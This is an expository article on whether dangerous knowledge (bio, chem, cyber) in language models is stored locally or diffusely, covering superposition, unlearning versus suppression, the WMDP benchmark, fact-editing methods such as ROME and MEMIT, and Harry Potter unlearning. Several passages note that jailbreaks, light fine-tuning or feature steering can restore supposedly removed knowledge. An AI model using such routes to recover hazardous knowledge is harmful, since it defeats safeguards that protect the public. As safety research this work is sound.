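# Which dangerous knowledge domains are localized in language models and which are diffuse

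## What it means for knowledge to be localized or diffuse

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text that include virology papers, chemistry handbooks and hacking tutorials, so they pick up some knowledge that could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Developers would like to remove that knowledge and keep the rest. How well they can do so depends on where the model stores it. If its knowledge of virology is localized, meaning stored in one small part of the model, a developer could remove that part and lose little else. If that knowledge is diffuse, the numbers that produce answers about viruses also produce answers about medicine and ordinary biology. Removing it then damages the model's knowledge of those subjects too, and the developer has to decide how much damage to accept.

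Knowledge is *localized* when a small, identifiable part of a model holds it, and *diffuse* when it is spread across many weights, most of which also serve other knowledge or skills. Knowledge of one subject may be localized while knowledge of another is diffuse, so each domain has to be examined separately. A footballer's date of birth is a single association between a name and a date, whereas finding a security hole in a program takes much the same skill as finding any other bug.

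A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each vector separately. The MLP block multiplies the vector by one grid of weights, sets negative results to zero or close to it, and multiplies the result by a second grid. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Many researchers regard the MLP blocks as the main store of facts. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore edited only those blocks when they tried to delete hazardous knowledge.

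During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training algorithm shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a huge number of tokens. The loss does not favor storing subjects separately. If one group of weights lowers the loss on both toxicology and pharmacology, there is no pressure to form a second group. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It can add knowledge, change behavior, or bring back knowledge that seemed to be gone.

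### Storage, access and separability

People who call a domain localized can mean three different things, which are easily confused. They may mean *storage*, that few weights hold the knowledge. They may mean *access*, that one direction in the model's internal activity signals the topic, so that a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a vector is high when the text is about, say, nerve agents and low otherwise. Or they may mean *separability*, that a developer can remove the knowledge without greatly harming other abilities. Developers want separability, but neither storage nor access implies it.

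A model with two weights is enough to show this. Let *a* = 5 and *b* = 1.

- **Storage alone.** The dangerous answer uses *a* and nothing else, and so does a harmless answer. One weight holds the dangerous knowledge, which is as local as storage gets. But any change to *a* that spoils the dangerous answer spoils the harmless one as well.
- **Separability alone.** The dangerous answer uses the difference *a* − *b*, which is 4, and the harmless answer uses the sum, which is 6. Now the dangerous knowledge takes up every weight the model has. Yet a developer can set both weights to 3, and the difference falls to 0 while the sum stays at 6.
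- **Access alone.** The dangerous answer again uses *a* − *b*, but one harmless skill uses *a* and another uses *b*. The model also computes a flag, a number that is 1 when the text concerns the dangerous topic and 0 when it does not. Anyone can detect the topic from the flag. The knowledge still sits in both weights, and no change to them removes it without breaking a harmless skill.

The storage and separability cases don't need a flag. For example, the model might track the topic through two numbers, *p* and *q*, each either 0 or 1, with the topic present when exactly one of them is 1. Then no single direction indicates the topic, because any weighted sum of *p* and *q* has the same average over the two cases with the topic as over the two without.

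Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, tests access. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a model's internals on six levels. "A decoder can read this value" is only the second level, while "changing this value changes behavior through the claimed pathway" is the fifth. A failed probe proves even less, since a linear probe can miss what a nonlinear decoder reads well. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite a case in which probes had low accuracy on models after the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, but jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still drew out the knowledge.

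Testing whether knowledge is separable requires trying to remove it, then measuring both how much of it remains and how much the model's other abilities decline. Even then, separability is a matter of degree. If one method fails, a better one might do less damage. Even a successful removal shows only that the measured abilities survived.

### Superposition

One of these claims can be true while another is false, partly because of *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild the list. A feature here is anything about the input that a model might track, such as whether the text mentions a particular person. When all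 the features were active all the time, the networks kept only as many as the middle layer had dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, the networks kept more features than dimensions, with some interference between them.

Three features in two dimensions is the easiest case to check by hand. If the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is a set of arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

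A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866)

The two coordinates are two neurons. Any two arrows have an overlap (inner product) of −0.5. Suppose only A is active, at strength 1. Reading along A gives 1, and reading along B or C gives −0.5. If the network sets negative readings to zero, it recovers all three concepts' values exactly from two neurons. Elhage and colleagues measure the space each concept gets by dividing its arrow's squared length by the sum of all the arrows' squared overlaps with its direction. Here that is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension.

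This arrangement can fail when several concepts are active at once. If A, B and C are all active at equal strength, their arrows add up to zero, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which nothing is active. The arrangement is still worthwhile because rare concepts are seldom active together.

Suppose we delete A by *projecting it out*, which means subtracting from every vector its component along A. This also removes part of B and C. B becomes (0, 0.866), so its squared length falls from 1 to 0.75, and C's falls by the same amount. B and C now point in exactly opposite directions. Before the deletion, a text with both B and C active gave a reading of 0.5 for each. Afterwards they cancel, and both readings are 0.

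B is a single direction, but it takes both neurons to express it. A researcher who searched for B one neuron at a time would call it diffuse, while one who searched among directions would find it in one place. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a typical direction includes some contribution from nearly all of them.

Removing one concept damages another when their directions overlap, not simply because both are spread over the same neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts at right angles, each represented by one neuron. When the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles, so projecting out one leaves the other intact.

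In a full-sized model, a wide layer can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so deleting one concept may remove very little of any other. But a domain such as virology contains many concepts. Suppose it takes up 1,024 independent directions in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. Projecting out all of them removes, on average, 1,024/4,096 of the squared length of a randomly oriented direction, which is a quarter, as in the triangle. Training does not place concepts at random, so neighboring subjects would probably lose more than a quarter and remote ones less. Still, the calculation suggests that how much other knowledge is lost depends on the size of the domain as well as its subject.

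Elhage and colleagues used tiny networks and synthetic data, and wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". There are signs that weights share space the way activity does. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this "weight superposition" and have come to see it as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behavior on one example. If so, stored knowledge is also harder to locate, because some of the weights that connect two concepts are by-products of sharing space and carry no knowledge about either.

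### Suppression and removal

When a developer edits a model and it stops answering questions about nerve agents, the edit may have *removed* the knowledge, so that the model would have to learn it again, or only *suppressed* it, so that it is still in the weights and can return. In the two-weight model, for example, the developer can suppress knowledge by blocking every answer for which the flag is 1. This stops the dangerous answers but leaves *a* and *b* unchanged.

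*Unlearning* is the usual word for changing a trained model so that it either loses certain knowledge or stops showing it, but some researchers think the word shouldn't cover both. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for procedures that produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without a precisely specified set of data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, draw a similar line between removing information from a model's parameters and suppressing it in the outputs. They also doubt that retraining from scratch, which much of the field treats as the gold standard, is enough to remove knowledge. A developer can leave a particular paper on designing viruses out of the training data, but can't exclude "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" by leaving out a single file, because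 a model can piece it together from many texts.

That difficulty affects whole domains. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Someone has to choose the *forget set* (the texts or questions a model should lose) and the *retain set* (those it should keep), and the same domain can look more or less separable depending on that choice.

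For single facts, Deeb and Roger offer a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the true answer, *θ* the weights after training and *U* the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, had the organization started in 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

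Nobody can directly compute whether a real model's weights still contain a piece of knowledge, so researchers test for it by retraining the model. If a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, it was in the weights all along, but if that takes as much text as teaching it to a model that never had it, removal is the better explanation. Studies often leave out the comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, although the test depends on it. Deeb and Roger object that the number of fine-tuning steps alone has no reliable baseline, and that some methods only make fine-tuning slower, which looks like removal when only steps are counted.

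Comparing an unlearned model with a baseline retrained without the forgotten content can change what we conclude from the unlearned model's recovery of that content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the expected contrast in language models, where fine-tuning on harmless text tends to revive the content in an unlearned model but ideally would not in a retrained one. *UNO* (2025) made the comparison for image generators and got opposite results on two datasets. Every unlearned model recovered less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. For language models, the baseline takes a lot of compute because it means training a whole model again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such baselines for biology by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had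 filtered the risky texts.

Deeb and Roger found a way around the problem that takes fewer resources. They split the facts to forget into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on one, and test it on the other. The retraining cannot have taught the model the second group, so if those facts return, the weights still contained them. If they don't return, that is weaker evidence that they are gone, since another attack might have recovered them. The test also depends on the facts being independent, which is plausible for a list of dates but much less so for a skill like reading code.

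Scores on a model's outputs cannot replace tests of this kind. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers using sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into many recognizable features. For most of the methods, steering the features of the supposedly forgotten class restored that class at high rates. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, gives a practical reason why suppression is popular: true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful. The survey presents this as an engineering problem, but we would also expect it if most knowledge were diffuse.

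### The WMDP benchmark

Comparisons between dangerous domains rely heavily on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). According to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners developed the test. The center convened the consortium with the data company Scale AI. The first release had 4,157 questions. The current version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and cost over $200,000 to develop.

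| Domain | Questions | Sampling margin at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | ±2.7 points |
| Chemistry | 408 | ±4.9 points |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | ±2.2 points |

The margins are ordinary 95% intervals for that number of questions. A four-point change in chemistry could easily be noise.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They started with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each step. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. Two more experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question gave away sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the whole set of questions against US export controls.

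The questions are proxies because a public list of real weapons knowledge would help the people it was meant to stop. Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or a component of it. Research on enhancing pathogens, for instance, is a precursor to making new ones. To test whether the proxy works, they used 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology, but they ran no such check for chemistry or cybersecurity.

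The parts of the WMDP benchmark also test different abilities. Of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, 1,242 concern finding weaknesses and turning them into attacks, and many of those require interpreting assembly code, source code or captured network traffic. A model may work out the answers without having memorized anything about attacks. In chemistry, the largest category, with 127 of 408 questions, is general knowledge of the materials and their properties. The biology questions draw more on published findings about viruses and laboratory methods. So when two domains behave differently on WMDP, the cause may be a difference between recall and skill, or between specialist and general knowledge, as much as a difference in where the model stores each subject.

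Four-way multiple choice also has weaknesses. A model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could answer part of the biology set from the options alone, so they put together a more robust subset of 868 questions. Deeb and Roger had to filter the benchmark before using it, because some questions tested skills and others relied on the same piece of information. Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not make a model dangerous, as it may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. That seems fair for an unedited model, but it is not a safe inference after unlearning, and Li and colleagues themselves say that question-answering accuracy cannot establish whether the knowledge has fully gone. Yoon and colleagues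 interpret WMDP as measuring the suppression of a capability.

### Share removed

Models start from different scores in different domains, so a drop in percentage points is a poor basis for comparison. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on WMDP's biology questions and 44.0% on its cybersecurity questions. A fall of ten points would wipe out about a quarter of what it knew above chance in biology and more than half in cybersecurity. The *share removed* corrects for this:

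share removed = (before − after) / (before − chance)

If a model's score falls from 75% to 35% and chance is 25%, the share removed is (75 − 35)/(75 − 25) = 40/50, or 80%. Dividing the fall by 75 would give only 53%, because this counts lucky guesses as knowledge. The share removed is unstable when the starting score is close to chance, since the denominator is small, and it exceeds 100% if the edited model scores below chance. Because it is calculated only from scores, it can be 80% or more even when a model has merely suppressed its knowledge.

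The same formula measures the damage to other abilities. The usual test is MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects and also offers four options per question. An edit that separates a domain cleanly has a high share removed on WMDP and a share near zero on MMLU. However, the MMLU average can hide large losses in individual subjects. If an edit lowers accuracy in one neighboring subject from 55% to chance (25%), an average that weights all 57 subjects equally falls by about half a point.

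## Facts about named people, places and things

The idea that a model stores knowledge in a compact place comes mostly from studies of simple facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). Triples are convenient to study because each has one short answer and databases contain thousands of them. Later work only partly supports the view, from 2022, that a model stores each triple in a spot small enough to find and rewrite.

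### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which looks for the point inside a model where an answer becomes available. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the numbers for one prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves every vector, one for each token at each layer.
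2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors of "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher runs the noisy prompt again, but at one token and one layer overwrites the corrupted vector with the clean one from step 1. The remaining layers then compute as usual. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the *indirect effect* of that vector.

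Repeating step 3 for every token and layer produces a map of where restoring a vector helps recover the answer. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, or nearly half. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also helped, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

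At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP blocks' output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues also froze the MLP blocks in their corrupted state, restoring clean vectors in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that the middle MLP blocks take in the subject's name and add the subject's properties to the vector, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

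Tracing locates facts less precisely than this account suggests. When researchers trace MLP blocks, they usually restore several neighboring layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored ten for the Space Needle, and GPT-J, the model they mainly studied, has only 28. Tracing also tests a model's activations rather than its weights. If restoring a vector in layer 15 brings back "Seattle", the vector carries information about Seattle, but the weights that supplied it could be in any layer up to layer 15.

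### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues tested the weights themselves by editing them with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes *W*, the second weight matrix in a single MLP block. They treat this matrix as a lookup table. The neuron values when the model processes "Space Needle" form a key *k*, and the output *Wk* is the value, which carries the information the model retrieves about the building. The matrix can still act as a lookup table under superposition because, as *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) points out, the weights then link directions instead of single neurons.

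Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first finds *k* by averaging the neuron values at the last token of the name over a set of random opening texts. It then searches for an output *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally it replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

where *C* records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction among the keys, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, so the new fact is in place. The change is a single column times a single row, which is what "rank-one" means.

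For any other key *q*, the output shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) times (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*q*)/(*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*). How much the edit damages another fact therefore depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited one, and *C* reduces the damage along directions that many keys share. For example, suppose there are two neurons, *k* = (1, 1), and ordinary text activates the first neuron twice as strongly as the second, so that *C* is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The output for a fact with key (1, 0) then shifts by 20% of *v* − *Wk*, and the output for one with key (0, 1) shifts by 80%. Without *C*, both would shift by 50%.

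Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements for a model to adopt. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

| Method | New answer beats the true one | Same, with the question reworded | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
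| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it scored 99.9% and 99.1% on the first two measures, and the score for similar subjects fell from 83.0% to 78.9%.

These scores are impressive but weaker evidence of compact storage than they seem. The last column compares two answers, so guessing would give about 50%. By the share-removed formula, one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL removed (78.1 − 75.4)/(78.1 − 50), or about a tenth, of the model's above-chance accuracy on similar subjects. The edited matrix is also large, with about ten million entries in GPT-2 XL, and a rank-one edit generally changes nearly all of them slightly.

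### Whether tracing finds the right weights

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still counts this line of work as strong evidence that MLP blocks are a site of factual storage. The dispute is over more precise claims about where facts are stored. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, then editing that layer should work better than editing others. Hase and colleagues tested this by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew and editing each one at a range of layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for that model, the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero.

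The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain, but tracing accounted for only about a fiftieth of what the choice of layer left unexplained. With other editing methods and goals there was more variation to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Of those goals, erasing a fact is the closest to what a developer would want for dangerous knowledge.

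Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, a successful edit to a layer doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) give a possible reason in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in two models with 8 billion parameters. They let a few chosen layers process Merkel's name and supplied the layers between them with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They then looked for a minimal set of layers that still produced "German". Most facts needed more than one layer, and these layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one backup, a different and usually deeper set of layers that could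 produce the same answer. A developer who disables one set may therefore leave another that can still produce the fact.

On that view, an edit succeeds because it acts on a stage that recall must pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. Hochman and colleagues also infer that storage itself is distributed. That inference is less certain, because by their definition a necessary layer might only convert the vector into a form that later layers can use.

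The most extreme claim of localization was that a fact could be traced to between two and five "knowledge neurons". Dai and colleagues made this claim in 2022, as Niu, Liu and colleagues recount in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). Their method scores a neuron by raising its value from zero to its normal level and adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds along the way. A neuron qualifies if it scores highly on enough different wordings of the fact. In the version that Niu and colleagues ran, the search adjusts how many wordings are enough until two to five neurons remain, so the small number is partly built into the procedure.

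Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar and found equally compact results. In BERT, one neuron responded to "this" and "that" and another to "these" and "those". But switching off such neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one, so it seems to track which words occur together as much as any grammatical rule. They also cite success rates of 1.66% to 47.86% for editing facts through knowledge neurons, depending on the model and dataset.

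They conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. This is partly a disagreement about what counts as knowledge. Still, if a handful of neurons held a fact, changing them should change the answer much more often than it does.

### What an edit misses and what it breaks

Changing one answer is also much easier than changing what a model knows. If an edit gives a person a different mother, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested for such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only successful edits and only questions about facts the model already knew. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model, the editing method and the set of facts.

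After ROME edited a fact in GPT-2 XL, the model correctly answered 26.5% of questions about facts that followed logically from the edit and about 38% of questions that combined the edited fact with a second one. It correctly answered only 37.6% of questions about other facts concerning the same subject, which the edit should not have changed. ROME's good record of preserving facts about similar subjects therefore does not extend to other facts about the edited subject. Results were better on larger models. The best results came from stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. The models could infer many of the consequences of a fact stated in the prompt, but editing the weights did not reliably produce those consequences.

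A fact that has been edited out of a model's answer to one question can still appear when the question is asked another way. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem, explaining that the model stores the two directions of an association separately and each needs its own edit. After another edit by Niu and colleagues, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the stage where the model looks a fact up instead of the later stage where it extracts the answer, arguing that an attacker might find another way to extract a fact the model has already looked up.

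All these studies lack an independent record of where the facts are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created one by training facts into known weights. They divided 1,200 fictional people from PANORAMA, a dataset of profiles with email addresses, phone numbers and other details, into six groups. They let the texts about each group update only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They did this in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, then tried to remove the facts about half of the groups with three unlearning methods.

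Boglioni and colleagues scored precision by measuring how often a weight from the target set showed more sign of the edit than a weight from outside it, so chance would give 0.5. The best of the three methods scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, although it had almost stopped that model from giving the addresses out. AlphaEdit, a recent descendant of ROME, was no more precise, even when they compared only weights in the matrices it can edit. They also gave a simple method the location of the facts, and it scored 0.915. When they then fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details, the models edited with that method leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses, but the best of the ordinary methods protected phone and license numbers equally well.

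The experiment placed facts in a random 5% of the weights, which is artificial, so it doesn't show where a normal model would store an email address. It does show that a method can stop a model from giving an answer while mostly changing the wrong weights. Boglioni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues which, like Hase's, found that targeting the weights a localization method identifies isn't what makes unlearning succeed.

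### Editing thousands of facts

A dangerous domain contains many facts, so the cumulative damage from editing them matters. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME into MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions and to 89.7% of reworded ones. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they applied ROME to the same facts one at a time, only 21.0% of the edits held and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

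The unrelated facts were a random sample, though, and Meng and colleagues had warned in the ROME paper that random facts are a poor measure of damage because most of it falls on similar subjects. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as MEMIT's edits to GPT-J accumulated, the model's accuracy on similar subjects declined steadily, and it lost some of the facts that earlier edits had added. MEMIT lost slightly more than a third as many of these added facts as ROME. Many slightly harmful edits can thus do a lot of harm together, which fits the earlier calculation that the loss grows with the number of directions removed.

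### Facts in removable weights

Developers could also decide before training where facts should go. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) did this for Wikipedia in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, assigning removable neurons to each article rather than to each fact. Each MLP block in their 1-billion-parameter model contains 500 neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article activates its own set of 100 sinks, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title.

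The training method does not specify which facts go in the sinks. When a fact appears in only one article, the shared neurons and that article's sinks both start to learn it. Training on other articles interferes with the fact in the shared neurons but much less in the sinks, so the sinks learn it first. Once they have, the loss on that fact is low, and training does little to keep it in the shared neurons. Facts that appear in many articles end up in the shared neurons.

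Wikipedia has about 6 million articles, so each sink neuron is shared by about 75,000 of them. Each article has 100 sink neurons, and two articles have on average only 1.25 in common, so each combination is almost unique to its article. This is a realistic example of knowledge that is separable even though it shares all its weights with other knowledge.

To test removal, Ghosal and colleagues turned off an article's sinks and turned on those of the most similar article. The model then lost most of the facts that appeared only in the first article and kept those that other articles also contained. Some facts found only in the first article survived, but a model retrained without that article could also supply them, presumably by inference. Two standard unlearning methods damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as the facts they were meant to remove. The model with sinks averaged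 56.0% on four general benchmarks, against 55.5% for an ordinary model, so the design did not measurably reduce general performance.

The method can only remove what somebody defined as a unit before training, and nobody has tried it on a much larger model. Turning sinks off also leaves their weights in place, so a developer who publishes the model would have to set those weights to zero permanently. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option but only switch sinks on and off in their experiments. Each permanent deletion would remove 1/80 of the pool, so after about 55 articles half of the sinks would be gone, along with much of what they hold for everything else.

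How separable a fact is depends partly on how the model was built. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and unlearning methods. Models with less entangled representations lost less of what they were supposed to keep.

### Which sense of localization holds for single facts

The evidence for localization is strongest for how models access facts about a named entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organization, whatever the question about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a candidate for each of 200 well-known names, and 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. When they reversed and tripled the output of the neuron for Barack Obama, a normalized score for recalling facts about Obama fell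 from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

They also replaced names with "X" and activated the matching neuron. Among questions the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was then in its top five guesses 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated the wrong neuron. The same neuron often responded to misspellings of the name and to its equivalents in other languages. The evidence from six other models was weaker, and all the names were popular.

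Such a neuron identifies the subject, and the facts about that subject can still be stored anywhere downstream. Silencing the neuron would suppress everything the model knows about Obama, including harmless facts, but would leave all of it in the weights.

Facts about named people, places and things are only loosely localized. Models rely heavily on the MLP blocks of the early and middle layers to recall them, but there is no good evidence that a typical fact is stored in a single layer, let alone in a few neurons.

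A developer can easily replace a model's answer to one question, but nobody has shown that an ordinarily trained model can lose a fact in all its forms without losing much else about the same subject. A pruning test, discussed later under features and weights, also failed to remove factual knowledge cleanly. Named facts are therefore a less demanding standard for localization than their reputation suggests. Difficulty removing virology from a model would not by itself show that virology is more diffuse than the location of the Space Needle.

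## A fictional world: Harry Potter

A fictional world contains many more facts than a single name-and-date association, but it looks easier to remove than a science. Names like "Hogwarts" and "Quidditch" appear almost nowhere except in text about Harry Potter, so a developer can easily tell which passages to put in the forget set. Little other knowledge depends on the fictional world, whereas a model that knows nothing about viruses will struggle to explain vaccines. If any whole domain is separable in an ordinary model, we expect it to be one like this.

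### Training on altered predictions

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) is the best-known attempt to make a model forget the novels. It used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The paper explains what goes wrong with the obvious approach, which is to train the model on the novels with the loss reversed, so that it is penalized for every correct prediction. When Harry introduces himself with the words "My name is", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" mostly damages its handling of the phrase "my name is". And if training lowers the probability of "Ron" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model predicts "Hermione" instead.

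They wanted instead to train the model toward the word that a model without the books would have predicted, which they call the generic prediction. To estimate it, they first made a *reinforced model* by fine-tuning Llama further on the novels and on synthetic discussions of them. This model brings up Harry Potter at the slightest hint, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Words that score higher in the reinforced model than in the original are therefore likely to come from the books. If *v* is the list of scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities, then

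*v*(generic) = *v*(original) − *α* · max(0, *v*(reinforced) − *v*(original))

with *α* = 5. For example, suppose that after "Harry went back to class, where he saw", the original model scores "Ron" at 10, "Hermione" at 9 and "his" at 7, and the reinforced model scores them at 11, 10.5 and 7. The generic scores are then 5, 1.5 and 7, so "his" wins. But the reinforced model might know the plot well enough to prefer Hermione at this point, and give 9.5 to "Ron" and 10.5 to "Hermione". In that case "Ron" stays at 10 and "Hermione" drops to 1.5, which makes "Ron" more likely than before.

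Because of such failures, Eldan and Russinovich added a dictionary. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to list the distinctive terms in passages of the text and suggest a generic replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". The dictionary had about 1,500 terms. They then ran the original model on the translated passages and used its predictions in place of *v*(original) in the formula. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model to produce the resulting generic words when given the *untranslated* passages. After 120 steps of fine-tuning, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero.

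The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for Llama's original training. These are some of the scores:

| Measure | Before | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, judged from completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, judged from token probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 57.7% | 55.7% |
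| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.7% | 76.0% |

For the first Familiarity score, the model continues 300 passages. A continuation counts as 1 if it contains a name or detail unique to the books, and as 0.2 if it contains only something typical of them, such as a mention of wizards. A score of 0.007 is equivalent to about two of the 300 continuations counting as 1.

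The model's general ability fell slightly. By the share-removed formula, it lost about 14% of its above-chance accuracy on ARC-challenge but only 3% on PIQA. Eldan and Russinovich also found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and published the model so that others could look for more.

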